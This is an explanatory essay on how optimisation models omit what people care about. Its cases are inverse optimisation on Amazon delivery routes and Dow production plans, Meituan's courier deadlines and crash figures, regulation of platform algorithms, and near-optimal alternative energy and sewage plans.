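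A planner often doesn't need an exact value of *w*. If the choice is between 25 minutes with 4 hard stops and 29 minutes with 3, the routes tie at *w* = 4, so the 25-minute route is better for every value from 1 to 3. The planner can check this by solving the problem at *w* = 1 and *w* = 3. If the same route is best at both, it is also best at every value in between. If the best routes differ, the records aren't enough to choose between them, and someone needs to ask the driver.

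### Results on Amazon's routes

Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues tested inverse optimisation on the Amazon data. They compared their score with the official contest results afterwards, but had not entered the contest.

Amazon had altered the coordinates of the stops to protect customers' privacy, which made it difficult to learn preferences about individual addresses. The researchers used Amazon's planning zones instead. Drivers usually finish one zone before moving to the next, and about 85% of the time two consecutive stops lie in the same zone. Every leg from one zone to another has its own weight, which the algorithm learns separately for each depot:

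1. Start with the straight-line distance between the zones as the weight of each leg.
2. Take one recorded route. Add 1 to the weight of every leg the driver used, subtract 1 from all the others, and find the best route under these altered weights.
3. Compare this with the driver's route. Lower the original weight of each leg that only the driver used, and raise the weight of each leg that only the computed route used. No weight may fall below zero.
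4. Move to the next recorded route, and go through the whole set five times, in a new random order each time.

The altered weights in step 2 put the driver's route at a disadvantage, so the learned weights have to favour it by a clear margin. Without this, the algorithm could set every weight to zero, and any route would count as the best because all of them would tie. Written as a formula, the quantity that the algorithm tries to reduce is

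loss = θ·*x̂* − minimum over *x* of (θ·*x* − number of legs in only one of the two routes)

averaged over the recorded routes. To plan a new round, the method finds the best order of zones under the learned weights and then arranges the stops by travel time while keeping to that order.

A general version of inverse optimisation scored 0.0535, which would have ranked 11th among the 48 models that Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues count in the final round (Merchán and colleagues count 45 final submissions). The tailored version scored 0.0302, which would have ranked second. With only a fifth of the training data, it scored 0.0334 and would still have ranked second.

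The tailored version used a different learning algorithm, but it also included penalties that the researchers had set by hand. Amazon gives each zone a code, such as G-11.2H. Zones whose codes start with the same letter and number (here G-11) belong to one region, and those that also share the last letter (H) belong to one area. Drivers tend to finish one area before starting another, and one region before moving to the next, and consecutive zones in their routes usually have codes that differ by one step. The penalties were for breaking these patterns. They were much larger than the starting weights, so they largely fixed the order of the zones, and the learned weights decided the rest.

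Amazon devised the zone codes, so the routes may not reveal drivers' private knowledge. Drivers may visit the zones in code order because it works well on the street, or because Amazon's software or the way the van was packed suggested that order. Researchers would need the planned sequence to tell these explanations apart. As with Google's trip records, an algorithm that learns from the drivers may partly be copying the company's existing system.

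The learned weights may still contain local knowledge. Where the algorithm changed a weight, it changed it by 28.6% on average. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues interpret an increase as a sign that drivers avoid going directly from one zone to the other. As with Google's corrections for single roads, the reason is unknown.

The winning team learned rules rather than weights. Its method, which Cook, Held and Helsgaun call constrained local search in *Just Passing Through*, finds similar past routes, identifies which groups of stops drivers keep together and which they visit first, and applies these patterns as constraints on the new route. Entries based on inverse reinforcement learning did poorly. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues attribute this to treating a long round as a series of separate steps, which creates too many possible situations to calculate.

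### What production planners were optimising

The thousands of weights in the Amazon study don't correspond to named considerations. Dixit, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization*, instead started with a list of things that planners might care about, learned a weight for each, and asked an expert whether the results made sense.

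The planners worked at a Dow chemical plant that makes eight products in a fixed order on a single production unit. They decided how long to make each product before switching to the next. Dixit and colleagues had 70 of their plans, each covering 200 time periods. They used 50 for learning and 20 for testing, and repeated this with five random splits.

After interviewing a planner, they put seven terms in the objective:

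- the cost of holding stock
- stock below or above the desired range when production of a product starts (two terms)
- stock below or above the desired range when production of it ends (two terms)
- production cycles of irregular length
- gaps in production

Holding stock was the only item with a readily available price. An objective that counted only this cost predicted much lower stock levels than the planners kept, and predictions improved as the researchers added the other terms. When all the terms were included, the weight on holding cost was zero. The expert confirmed that planners never calculate this cost directly. They control stock by keeping it within the desired ranges, and would rather have too much than lose sales.

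Dixit and colleagues turned the weights into eleven statements about how planners think, and the expert accepted nine. One rejected statement was that planners pay more attention to stock at the end of a production run than at the start. The expert said that if anything the reverse was true, since planners can still revise the plan before the run ends. When the researchers allowed the weights to change over the 200 periods, the method found the order the expert had described. A single set of weights had apparently averaged over priorities that change as the deadline approaches.

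The other rejected statement was that planners balance production gaps against stock levels. The expert said planners almost never leave the plant idle on purpose, so the weight on gaps should have been much larger. But the records contained a few short gaps that nobody could explain. A very large weight would have made those plans look like terrible choices, so the method produced a smaller one.

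The parcel example has the same weakness. Suppose the driver takes the 30-minute route on 99 mornings and the 27-minute route once, because of a blocked road that is missing from the data. The 27-minute route is the best choice only if *w* is at most 1, while the other 99 mornings require *w* to be at least 1, so only *w* = 1 fits all the records. That one morning narrows the range from 1–3 to a single number, which makes the result look more precise.

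The expert's agreement is useful evidence, but it came from one person, and the study treated the several planners who had made the plans as a single decision-maker. Some weights also remained ambiguous after the interview. A large penalty for running low on one product could mean that its customers matter more, or that its sales forecast is always too low. If the forecast is the problem, the company should correct it rather than change the objective.

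### Repairing a model from its users' corrections

Dow's planners could help list the possible terms in advance. But learning weights is not enough when nobody has thought of the missing term. In *TACIT*, Bouscary, Molinaro and colleagues (2026) try to infer the missing part of a model from cases in which users replaced its plan with another.

One of their examples is a delivery company whose model minimises total distance. The company also dislikes any single route longer than *D* miles, but the model leaves this out. The complete objective is

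total distance + λ × number of routes longer than *D*

No change to the existing distance weights can reproduce this in general. Reproducing it requires a new variable for each vehicle that records whether its route is too long, a constraint that links this variable to the route's length, and values for λ and *D*. Even then, planners' corrections usually give only a range for these values. For example, a planner who accepts 12 extra miles to remove one long route shows only that λ is at least 12.

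TACIT uses a language model to read the existing formulation and the corrections, and to suggest what kind of term or rule might be missing. An optimisation program then finds numbers that fit the corrections. TACIT also works in the other direction, where the program finds an inequality that separates the rejected plans from the accepted ones and the language model turns it into a sensible rule. For example, the model might round 0.98 and 1.03 to 1 and extend a rule about one warehouse to all of them.

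The language model contributes background knowledge that the corrections lack. In another of the paper's examples, a factory makes motors and machines, and every machine needs a motor, but the optimisation model omits this rule. It values each motor at 2 and each machine at 5, and recommends three machines and no motors. The user changes this to two of each. The right repair is to require at least as many motors as machines, but valuing each motor at 3 and each machine at 4 would also make two of each the best plan. If the factory can then handle only three items instead of four, the model with the altered values goes back to recommending three machines and no motors, while the model with the correct rule recommends two motors and one machine.

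Bouscary and colleagues tested the method on 38 faulty models, with 128 training cases for each. They counted a repair as successful if the repaired model's plans were feasible and within 1% of the best possible value in all 256 test cases. With the strongest language model they tried, at least one of five runs succeeded for 78.9% of the faulty models, compared with 60.5% when the language model worked alone. The average success rate for a single run was 64.2%, compared with 46.8% for the language model alone.

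In this benchmark, the simulated users always have a good reason for correcting a plan, because the researchers generated the corrections by solving the intended model. They justify this by saying that people keep the default plan unless they have a strictly better one. When the researchers allowed corrections up to 5% worse than the best plan, the success rate fell by 4.8 percentage points. This test covers small misjudgements, but not a user who misunderstands the plan or changes it for personal convenience.

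### When the recorded decision was not the best one

*Outperformance Inverse Optimization* (Kitaoka, 2026) drops the assumption that recorded decisions are the best available. Its method searches for weights that produce a plan at least as good as the recorded one on every attribute.

If the driver had taken a fourth route, with 32 minutes and 3 hard stops, no positive *w* could make that choice the best one, because the 30-minute route with 2 hard stops is better on both counts. Minimising the shortfall still gives an answer, *w* = 1, where the driver's route totals 35 and the best totals 32. But at that value the 30-minute route ties with the 27-minute one, so the algorithm might return the 27-minute route, which has 5 hard stops to the driver's 3. Kitaoka's criterion favours values between 1 and 3, for which the 30-minute route is the only best one.

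Kitaoka compared the two criteria in five experiments with synthetic and real data, using three optimisation methods in each. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, the new criterion's plans fell less far short of the recorded decisions on the individual attributes.

The criterion covers only the attributes that somebody has listed. If the 32-minute route passes the only public toilet on the round, a driver has a good reason to take it, and the 30-minute route is not an improvement. Minimising the shortfall also gets this wrong, because it treats the driver's detour as evidence about hard stops. Neither calculation can show that the toilet matters, but a large shortfall that recurs in the same place is a reason to go and look.

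A choice can also fit no weight because the driver is applying a limit. Suppose the options are 27 minutes with 5 hard stops, 31 with 3, and 33 with 1, and the driver takes the 31-minute route. Preferring it to the 27-minute route requires *w* to be at least 2, and preferring it to the 33-minute route requires *w* to be at most 1. No weight satisfies both conditions, even though neither of the other routes is both faster and has fewer hard stops. A driver with a bad back who can manage at most 3 hard stops, and otherwise wants to finish quickly, would choose the 31-minute route.

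Ren, Mohajerin Esfahani and Georghiou (2025) study cases like this in *Inverse Optimization via Learning Feasible Regions*, taking the objective as known and learning the constraints. In one of their examples, the cheaper of two power generators supplies all the electricity, so production switches abruptly when the other becomes cheaper. A smooth quadratic objective learned from these decisions predicts a gradual shift, whereas learning the constraints reproduces the switch. A researcher who considers only weights may therefore mistake a firm limit for a strange preference or an error.

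### Good reasons, habits and self-interest

Most of these methods assume, with some reason, that drivers and planners change routes for the better. Drivers can see things on the street that may not be on the software's map. They also have to deal with the effects of a bad plan, such as a long walk with a heavy parcel. Amazon's quality ratings offer some support too, since the evaluation routes did well on measures that included productivity and customer satisfaction. But each rating covers a whole route, so it does not show which changes helped, and a good route may contain several pointless ones.

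Habit is hard to detect from records alone. A driver may still follow a delivery order learned in the first week, before a new road opened. The driver's consistency makes the pattern easy to learn, but further repetitions add no evidence that there is a good reason for it.

A driver's reason for a habit may be real but self-interested, which raises a different problem. A driver who arranges the round to finish near home gains 15 minutes, and the employer may pay for the extra fuel. One who saves time by stopping in a cycle lane puts cyclists at risk. An algorithm that copies either habit applies it to every driver, including those who live on the other side of the city. The company and its drivers can fairly negotiate whether the objective should include the driver's convenience, but cyclists have no part in that negotiation.

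Comparing drivers gives a first indication of why they depart from the planned route. If many drivers skip the same stop and return to it later, the cause is probably at that address, such as a shop that doesn't open until ten. If one driver makes the same kind of change all over the city, the cause is more likely to be the driver. Agreement among drivers is weaker evidence if they train one another, because a bad habit can spread through a depot.

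Records that contain both the planned and the driven order allow a more direct check. *Last-mile delivery route deviations dataset* (Konovalenko and Iversen, 2024) provides such records for a logistics company in two countries, along with driver identification, arrival information, delivery windows and distances. Researchers can use them to work out how much distance a change added and whether the driver still met the delivery windows, but not what would have happened if the driver had followed the plan. To find out, a company could randomly assign similar rounds to the software's order or the driver's and compare working time, failed deliveries, injuries and complaints from residents.

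Asking drivers why they change a route takes less work, and their answers also determine where the correction belongs. A shop's opening hours should go into the data, a driver's limit on heavy lifting into the constraints, and a dislike of difficult parking into the objective as a weighted term. If the driver can't give a reason and the planned order works just as well, the change should be left out of the model.

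## Delivery deadlines and the safety of food couriers

Food couriers carry a few meals at a time, each with its own deadline, whereas a parcel driver can rearrange a whole day's round. On China's two largest food delivery platforms, couriers have lost money when a meal arrived late. The larger platform, Meituan, has more than five million active couriers and over 60 million orders a day, according to Liang, Luo and colleagues (2024), most of whom work for the company. Their paper, *Meituan’s Real-Time Intelligent Dispatching Algorithms Build the World’s Largest Minute-Level Delivery Network*, explains how Meituan's software assigns meals to couriers.

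### How an order reaches a courier

Every 30 seconds the software collects a city's new orders and goes through three stages:

1. For each courier who might take an order, it works out the route that courier would probably follow with the new order added.
2. It scores each pairing of order and courier. A "time score" measures how late the meal would be compared with the promised time, and a "distance score" measures how much further the courier would have to travel.
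3. It looks for the set of assignments with the best scores across the city.

Couriers keep moving, so all this has to take less than ten seconds. At lunchtime a courier may carry five orders, and the score for a group of orders isn't simply the sum of the scores for each one. Two meals from one restaurant to one office block might each add 2 km to a courier's route if assigned separately, but only 2 km in total if assigned together.

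The software combines the scores using weights that it adjusts over time, because lunchtime and mid-afternoon are so different. Liang and colleagues list a safe and stable environment, alongside decent wages, among the things couriers want. The distance score may improve safety, since a shorter trip means less time in traffic. But two couriers who arrive at the same minute get the same time score, even if one waited at every red light and the other ran them all.

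Platforms have a commercial reason to care about lateness. *Faster deliveries and smarter order assignments for an on-demand meal delivery platform* (Mao, 2025) uses data from a Chinese platform to study how early and late deliveries affect whether customers order again. That kind of data does not include couriers' injuries.

The time score also takes the promised time as given. Caixin's *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set* (2021) summarises a 2021 article on Meituan's WeChat account about how the company sets deadlines. The deadline is the longest of four estimates. A machine-learning model produces one from the details of the order and local supply and demand. Meituan calls the other three "protection times". One allows for the city's geography and traffic, another adds up how long each step usually takes, and the third depends mainly on distance.

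### From sixty minutes to thirty-eight

That explanation came a year after the Chinese magazine Renwu published a six-month investigation of couriers at Meituan and its main rival, Ele.me. Chuang (2020) translated it into English as "Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System". A former Meituan station manager told the magazine that the longest time allowed for a 3 km delivery was 60 minutes in 2016, 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. An Ele.me courier in Beijing saw the limit for a 2 km delivery drop from 32 minutes to 30 in October 2019. A second translation, True Story Award's *Takeout Delivery Drivers*, gives the new limit as 20 minutes, but in both versions the courier loses two minutes, so 30 is almost certainly right.

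These figures come from individual people's memories. Renwu also reports that the average delivery time across the industry fell by ten minutes between 2016 and 2019.

The deadline covers much more than riding, but riding is the part the courier controls, so a shorter deadline cuts heavily into riding time. Suppose a meal is ready 20 minutes after the customer orders it, and the courier needs 8 minutes at the other end to park, wait for a lift and hand it over. The table shows how fast the courier must ride the 3 km in between.

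| Time allowed | Average speed needed | Average speed needed if the food is 5 minutes late |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes (2016) | 6 km/h | 7 km/h |
| 45 minutes (2017) | 11 km/h | 15 km/h |
| 38 minutes (2018) | 18 km/h | 36 km/h |

Since April 2019, China has limited new electric scooters to 25 km/h. Under the 2016 deadline, this courier could almost have made the delivery on foot. Under the 2018 deadline, a small delay in the kitchen makes it impossible to deliver on time legally. None of the more than 30 couriers in Renwu's investigation had a scooter that met the new standard, and their scooters typically had top speeds of around 40 km/h.

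Couriers have some protection against slow kitchens. According to *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of the Algorithm-Mediated Labor of Online Food Deliverers* (2022), they can report a restaurant up to twice and get six more minutes each time, but only for that restaurant's order. If a courier waits 12 minutes for one meal while carrying two others with 5 minutes to spare, two reports extend the first order's deadline enough to cover the wait, but the other two orders are still 7 minutes late.

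Some deadlines were also too short because the app based them on routes that broke traffic law. A video blogger who worked for Meituan for a few days found that the app gave her walking directions, which ignore the direction of traffic, and estimated her time from that shortest route. The app told a courier in Guizhou to ride against the traffic for nearly 2 km. Like the low bridge in the first section, traffic law was a constraint missing from the route planner, so a courier who obeys it has to ride farther than the deadline allows for.

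Under the pay rules, gig couriers lost half the fee for a delivery if they were a minute late. One gig courier described a weekly Meituan bonus of 220 yuan for 200 orders, at least 97% of them on time. A courier with 200 orders would therefore lose the bonus on the seventh late one. Another courier remembered earning 6.5 yuan for a trip, and at that rate the lost bonus equals the fees for more than 30 deliveries.

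### Does hurrying shorten the next deadline?

Sun Ping, who studies couriers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, thinks that couriers help to tighten their own deadlines. In the True Story Award translation, she says that they ride faster to avoid penalties, the faster trips enter the platform's data, and the algorithm then sets shorter deadlines.

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows when this would happen. Suppose the platform sets each new deadline at the average recorded time plus 2 minutes, while couriers aim to arrive 3 minutes early in case something goes wrong. If the deadline is 38 minutes, they take 35, so the next deadline is 37. They then take 34, and the one after that is 36. In general,

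next deadline = present deadline − couriers' margin + platform's margin

The deadline keeps falling as long as the couriers' margin is the larger of the two. If nobody can make the trip in under 30 minutes, the deadline settles at 32 minutes, and every courier is riding as fast as they can.

The first half of this loop is documented. Synced (2019) reported that Meituan tracks couriers' movements, records each order's delivery time and uses the data to predict arrival times. *MRGRP* (2025) describes a newer Meituan system, trained on 10 million real routes to predict which routes couriers will take. Using those predictions reduced the average error in estimated arrival times by about 15%. A model that predicts couriers' behaviour more accurately will also reproduce their hurrying more accurately, unless somebody corrects for it.

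The second half, in which faster trips cause shorter deadlines, is an inference. Sun interviewed nearly a hundred couriers and some of the programmers, but she was not reporting the platforms' own records. The station manager's account suggests a simpler cause. Meituan sent him three notices between 2016 and 2019 to speed up deliveries, and cuts of 15 and 7 minutes look more like management decisions than gradual changes in the data.

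Deliveries can also get quicker without couriers riding faster, if they travel less distance per order. Liang and colleagues report that since Meituan introduced its present dispatch system in 2019, the average delivery time has fallen by 21% and the distance a courier travels per order by 24%. All three causes could have operated together.

Delivery records may understate how long trips take. Some couriers told Renwu that they marked meals as delivered while still waiting for the lift, despite a possible fine of 500 yuan if the customer complained. Each false entry makes the trip look several minutes shorter than it was. This helps couriers meet the current deadline but could shorten later ones. Sun (2019), in *Your order, their labor*, found more generally that couriers develop their own routines to manage and sometimes subvert the platforms' algorithms.

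A platform could test for the loop by training its prediction model twice, once on all trips and once on only those whose satellite tracks show no speeding or riding against traffic. The difference between the two predictions would indicate how much shorter each deadline is because couriers break the law.

### What the crash figures show

Couriers told Renwu that deadlines lead them to break traffic laws. One in Shanghai rides against traffic on almost every order and reckons it saves five minutes each time. Another estimated that obeying every rule would halve the orders he could deliver in a day.

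The number of crashes this causes is much less certain. In Chengdu, police recorded 196 crashes involving delivery riders over seven months of 2018, with 155 people killed or injured. Renwu describes this as one casualty a day, though it is closer to three every four days. For Shanghai, Sina's *Delivery rider's solution* (2020) reports 117 crashes involving parcel and food couriers in 2017, with 9 deaths and 134 injuries. HKU's *Food Delivery Platform* reports 325 crashes involving food couriers alone in the first half of 2019, with 5 deaths.

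On an annual basis, crashes in Shanghai rose more than fivefold while deaths hardly changed. Police are unlikely to overlook a death, so part of the increase in crashes may come from better recording. None of these figures adjusts for the growing number of couriers and orders, or compares couriers under tight and loose deadlines. Sun told Renwu that shrinking deadlines must be the most important cause of the rise in crashes. Her fieldwork gives her view weight, but police counts cannot confirm it.

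Careful riding doesn't remove the danger. One courier who said he had never run a red light or ridden against traffic still broke his ankle when a van hit him. Comparing crashes per million orders before and after a platform changes its deadlines, over similar distances and in similar weather, would provide better evidence. Meituan made such a change possible within days of the investigation.

### Eight more minutes

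Meituan apologised the day after the article appeared. It promised couriers eight more minutes per delivery, lower penalties and further extensions in dangerous weather, as Caixin's *Driven by Algorithms, Food Giants’ Delivery Riders Win Small Reprieve* (2020) reports. Ele.me added a button that lets customers offer to wait five or ten minutes longer. Critics complained that this passed the responsibility to customers.

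Whether an extra eight minutes lasts depends on how the platform adds it. In the model above, raising the deadline once from 32 minutes to 40 would achieve little, because the deadline would return to 32 after eight updates. But if the platform adds eight minutes to every new prediction, its margin becomes 10 minutes, which is more than the 3 minutes couriers try to keep spare, so the deadline rises until nobody needs to hurry.

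The protection times that Meituan described in 2021 could also stop deadlines from getting shorter. If the distance-based estimate is 36 minutes for this trip, the deadline stays at 36 however fast couriers ride. The estimate based on how long each step usually takes offers weaker protection, because hurrying shortens the usual time too. Meituan also said it was working on extra time for holiday rushes, extreme weather and slow restaurants, and on showing customers a range of arrival times instead of an exact minute. Caixin pointed out that this might not fix the unsafe routes.

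Other safety measures did not change the deadlines. Meituan's spot checks, which began in 2017, gave couriers five minutes to stop and photograph themselves in helmet and uniform, even during a delivery. Those who missed a check faced fines of 300 to 1,000 yuan. The app also interrupted trips with compulsory safety videos, and a bicycle hit one courier who had stopped at the roadside to watch. Meituan cited smart scooters and headsets as safety measures in The Nation's *China's Delivery Drivers Rage Against the Algorithm*, but none of the couriers Renwu spoke to had received or used the headset.

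Limits in the software also fail if managers can override them. Meituan's system stopped sending orders to a courier who already had 12. On stormy days, when the system was overloaded, station managers could assign orders by hand without limit, and one courier could end up with as many as 26.

### Regulating the objective

In July 2021 China's market regulator and six other government agencies issued guidance on food delivery. It asked platforms for minimum pay, insurance and more relaxed deadlines, and told them not to use the "strictest algorithm" to assess couriers, but to choose targets nearer the middle of the range. The guidance is unusual because it regulates how a company sets its targets as well as what happens on the road.

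The rule leaves room for interpretation because a target can be strict in several ways. Suppose trips take 26 to 45 minutes when couriers ride normally, and half take more than 34. A 26-minute deadline is the strictest, but a 34-minute deadline still makes half of normal trips late. If the platform also requires 97% of deliveries to be on time, most couriers will have to hurry. A regulator therefore needs to look at the deadline, the required on-time rate and the penalty together.

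Hema, a grocery chain that runs its own deliveries, has adopted the regulators' language in *盒马骑手配送算法原理及信息处理情况说明*, a public statement about its courier algorithm. The company says it never aims for the shortest time or the strictest algorithm. It says the predicted delivery time takes account of the number of boxes and orders, the type of order, the weather and the roads, and that new couriers get easier deliveries. Hema also says the statement protects users' legal right to know the algorithm's basic principles, purpose and main workings. In November 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China began a campaign against problems with platform algorithms, including delivery times so short that traffic violations and accidents increase.

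Regulators can also change couriers' incentives. In the Pudong district of Shanghai, police gave each courier 36 points and deducted 12 for not wearing a numbered vest, 6 for running a red light and 3 for riding against the traffic. Not wearing the vest therefore lost a courier four times as many points as riding against the traffic, although the vest itself prevents no collisions. Renwu's reporters watched one avenue and found that more than 70% of couriers wore the vest during the day, some of them while breaking other rules. Far fewer wore it after dark, when the police had gone off duty.

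### What a courier can learn from disclosed parameters

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, gives people who work through digital platforms, including food couriers, a right to information about the algorithms those platforms use. Article 9 requires platforms to tell them the main parameters an automated decision-making system takes into account and the relative importance of each. Platforms must also explain how a worker's own behaviour affects the decisions, which is the requirement most relevant to the feedback loop. Another article forbids platforms from using such systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their safety or health.

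Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law (Alvarado Caycho, 2026, *EU Platform Work Directive*). Progress was slow in August, according to Szabová (2026) in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*. The Czech Republic had published a draft act but expected its key provisions to come into force only in January 2027. Germany had still not published a draft by late September, when its upper house asked the government for a bill (Eurofound, 2026, *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive*). Hungary had taken no steps, according to CMS's undated guide *From gig to guarantee*.

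Even a full disclosure of weights can be hard to interpret. Suppose a platform says that lateness counts for 60% of its assignment score and extra distance for 40%, and that the lowest score wins:

score = 0.6 × minutes late + 0.4 × extra distance

Suppose one courier could deliver a meal 2 minutes late with no extra distance, for a score of 1.2, and another could deliver it on time by riding an extra 2.5 km. If the formula measures distance in kilometres, the second courier has the lower score, 1.0, and gets the order. If it measures distance in hundreds of metres, the second courier scores 10 and the first gets the order. The published percentages are the same in both cases, but a minute of lateness counts as much as 1.5 km of extra riding in the first case and 150 metres in the second. Couriers need to know the units as well as the weights. At Meituan, where the weights change over time,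 they would also need to know when each set applies.

Disclosure is most useful for finding attributes that the algorithm omits. If a complete list of parameters contains nothing about crash risk, traffic law or fatigue, couriers and their representatives can object without doing any calculations. If safety is on the list, they still need to know whether its weight is ever large enough to change a decision. They also cannot tell from the list whether the map uses walking directions, or whether the predictions come from trips on which people sped.

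Couriers can overcome some of these limits by pooling the offers they receive and inferring the algorithm's weights from them, as researchers do with parcel routes. A labour inspector could check the deadlines more directly. For each order in a sample of completed orders, the inspector would add up the actual wait at the restaurant, the riding time on a legal route at a legal speed, and the time needed to hand over the meal. The courier could not lawfully have met a deadline shorter than this total. The check requires order records and an accurate map, but the platform would not have to disclose its formula.

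## Least-cost energy plans and the alternatives that cost almost as little

A power station may run for forty years, so governments and grid companies use optimisation models to compare energy plans before anyone builds. The models work out what to build, when to build it and how to run it at the lowest total cost. *Identifying Dealbreakers and Robust Policies for the Energy Transition Amid Unexpected Events* (2025) uses a model of Belgium's energy system that chooses among 111 technologies and 28 resources for the years 2020 to 2050. The model limits greenhouse gas emissions with a constraint that gets tighter every year.

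The objective function usually adds up the costs of construction, maintenance, operation and fuel, and subtracts any income from selling energy. Later costs count for less, so €100 due in 20 years counts as about €50 at a discount rate of 3.5% and about €21 at 8%. A high discount rate therefore favours plants that are cheap to build and expensive to run.

These cost totals leave out local opposition and spoiled views. They include wages only as a cost, so a plan gets no credit for keeping a mining town in work. The total is also the same whoever pays. Lindner, Geis and colleagues (2025), in *PyPSA-DE*, found that Germany could reach net zero with a third less expansion of its power lines than the national grid plan proposes, saving at least €92 billion. Part of the saving depends on charging different electricity prices in different regions. The model treats this as an efficiency, but people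 in the regions with higher prices might object.

### Britain's electricity from 1990 to 2014

*Does cost optimization approximate the real-world energy transition?* (Trutnevyte, 2016) reviews two justifications that economists offer for minimising cost. One assumes a single planner who wants the best result for society, and the other assumes that markets will reach the same result by themselves. Trutnevyte tested whether a real country had followed the least-cost path.

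The test used a model of the UK's electricity supply from 1990 to 2014, in five-year steps. Trutnevyte gave it the historical demand and, as far as records allowed, the historical costs of fuel and construction. Maintenance costs had to come from later studies. The model found the cheapest way to meet demand over the whole period, and Trutnevyte used the same method to calculate the cost of what the UK actually built.

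Britain's path cost 16% more than the cheapest one at a discount rate of 3.5%, and 12% more at 8%. To see whether inaccurate data could explain the gap, Trutnevyte repeated the calculation 500 times at each rate with randomly varied costs, demand and technical data. The gap ranged from 13% to 23% at the lower rate and from 9% to 17% at the higher one.

The largest difference was that Britain built many gas-fired power stations in the 1990s, while the model built more coal and nuclear plants. Several things contributed to this:

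- The model knew that gas prices would rise after 2000, and investors did not.
- The government wanted new companies to compete with the established coal generators. The regulator let the regional electricity companies pass on the cost of buying from new gas plants, despite evidence that these could be more expensive than the plants they replaced.
- Pollution rules and the aftermath of the miners' strike held back coal, while debts and uncertain public support delayed nuclear power.
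- The model left out the costs of air pollution and of storing nuclear waste.

After 2005 Britain also built wind farms and other renewable plants to limit climate change, a goal the model did not include.

The gap shows that a least-cost plan can be a poor prediction even with nearly correct prices, but not that Britain got something worth the extra 9% to 23%. Some of the extra money bought competition and cleaner power, some was spent because of wrong guesses about gas prices, and a single percentage can't separate the two. Trutnevyte suggests rerunning such tests with the costs people expected at the time and a model that isn't given information about the future. Any remaining gap would be better evidence of aims other than cost.

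### Looking for different plans at nearly the same cost

If a model leaves out things that matter, its second-best or fiftieth-best plan may be the one people would prefer. E. Downey Brill, an engineer at the University of Illinois, made this argument in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning* (1979). Adding a few objectives doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose plan A costs 100 and emits 10 units of carbon, while plan B costs 103 and emits 10.5. An analysis of cost and carbon will discard B because A is better on both. But if A floods a valley and B doesn't, B may still be the better plan.

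Brill and his colleagues developed a way to find plans like B, called modelling to generate alternatives. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (1982) describes its purpose as producing a small number of plans that do well on the modelled issues but differ greatly in what they would have people build. Their first version, called Hop, Skip and Jump, works like this:

1. Find the lowest possible cost, *C*\*.
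2. Set a limit slightly above it, such as 5% more.
3. Among the plans within the limit, find the one that makes the least use of whatever the first plan used.
4. Repeat step 3, each time avoiding whatever any earlier plan used, until nothing new turns up.

Let *xₖ* be the amount of item *k* in a plan, such as the capacity of one type of power station, and let *K* be the set of items that earlier plans used. Steps 3 and 4 then solve

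minimise the sum of *xₖ* over all *k* in *K*

subject to cost ≤ (1 + ε) × *C*\* and all the original constraints

where ε is 0.05 for a 5% allowance. Cost has moved from the objective function into the constraints.

Suppose a region needs 100 units of electricity a year. Onshore wind costs €50 a unit, solar €52 and offshore wind €60, and any of them could supply the whole amount. These prices are invented, and the example ignores windless days and the lack of sun at night. The cheapest plan uses only onshore wind and costs €5,000, so with a 5% allowance a plan may cost up to €5,250.

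| Search | Onshore wind | Solar | Offshore wind | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | 100 | 0 | 0 | €5,000 |
| Least onshore wind | 0 | 100 | 0 | €5,200 |
| Least onshore wind and solar together | 75 | 0 | 25 | €5,250 |

Several plans contain no onshore wind, and the table shows the cheapest of these. A council that has just spent two years arguing about turbines might gladly pay 4% more for it than for the least-cost plan. That choice would show that the missing weight, the value to the council of avoiding a unit of onshore wind, is at least €2, without anyone having to estimate the value of a view beforehand.

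The example also shows why a small allowance can permit large changes. Moving a unit from onshore wind to solar costs €2, so an allowance of 0.5%, or €25, pays for moving 12.5 units. If solar cost €50.10 per unit, an allowance of 0.2% would pay for replacing every turbine. When two technologies cost nearly the same, the least-cost plan may use only one of them because of a price difference smaller than the error in the estimates.

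### Six sewage plants or eleven

In an early test, *Methods for Generating Alternative Solutions to Water Resources Planning Problems* (Chang, Brill and Hopkins, 1981) used a model of a region with 15 sources of wastewater and 12 possible sites for treatment plants. The model determined where to build plants and which sources to connect by sewer. Four of the sites had to have a plant. With an allowance of 10%, the search found three plans.

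| Plan | Treatment plants | Connecting sewers | Annual cost | Above lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 9 | $1,917,000 | – |
| Second | 9 | 7 | $2,076,000 | 8% |
| Third | 11 | 4 | $2,108,000 | 10% |

The first two plans differ in 23 out of a possible 24 ways, counting the plants and sewers added or removed. The third treats most of the sewage close to where it arises. Chang and colleagues point out that spreading the plants out might be better for water quality or make it easier to reuse the water later, neither of which was in the model. An official who saw only the first plan would have no reason to think about either. Seeing the alternatives draws attention to what the model left out, as seeing the new school times did for Boston's parents, but here it happens before the decision.

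### How much an energy plan can vary

Energy researchers have since applied the method to whole continents. Neumann and Brown (2019), in *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model*, studied a European electricity system that runs entirely on renewable power. A cost increase of only 0.5% allowed a wide range of investments. But even with a 10% increase, the system still needed either onshore or offshore wind, some hydrogen storage and some grid reinforcement. Knowing these requirements also helps a government see which decisions are safe to make while people are still arguing about the rest.

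In Trutnevyte's model of Britain, 500 alternative plans differed by 10 to 40 gigawatts in how much coal, gas, oil, nuclear or imported power they included. For comparison, a large power station supplies one to three gigawatts. The plans had a generous cost allowance, up to 23% above the minimum at the lower discount rate, because Trutnevyte set it to the largest gap found between the real and the least-cost path. It is therefore unsurprising that the range of their costs included what Britain really spent.

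Ranges for single technologies can mislead if people assume they can choose from each range independently. In the example with three technologies, a plan can omit either onshore wind or solar, but omitting both raises the cost to €6,000, 20% above the minimum. To account for this, *Broad Ranges of Investment Configurations for Renewable Power Systems* (2021) fixes the amount of one technology, such as solar, and then searches for the least and most of another. A public consultation could use the same method to show how each choice narrows the remaining ones.

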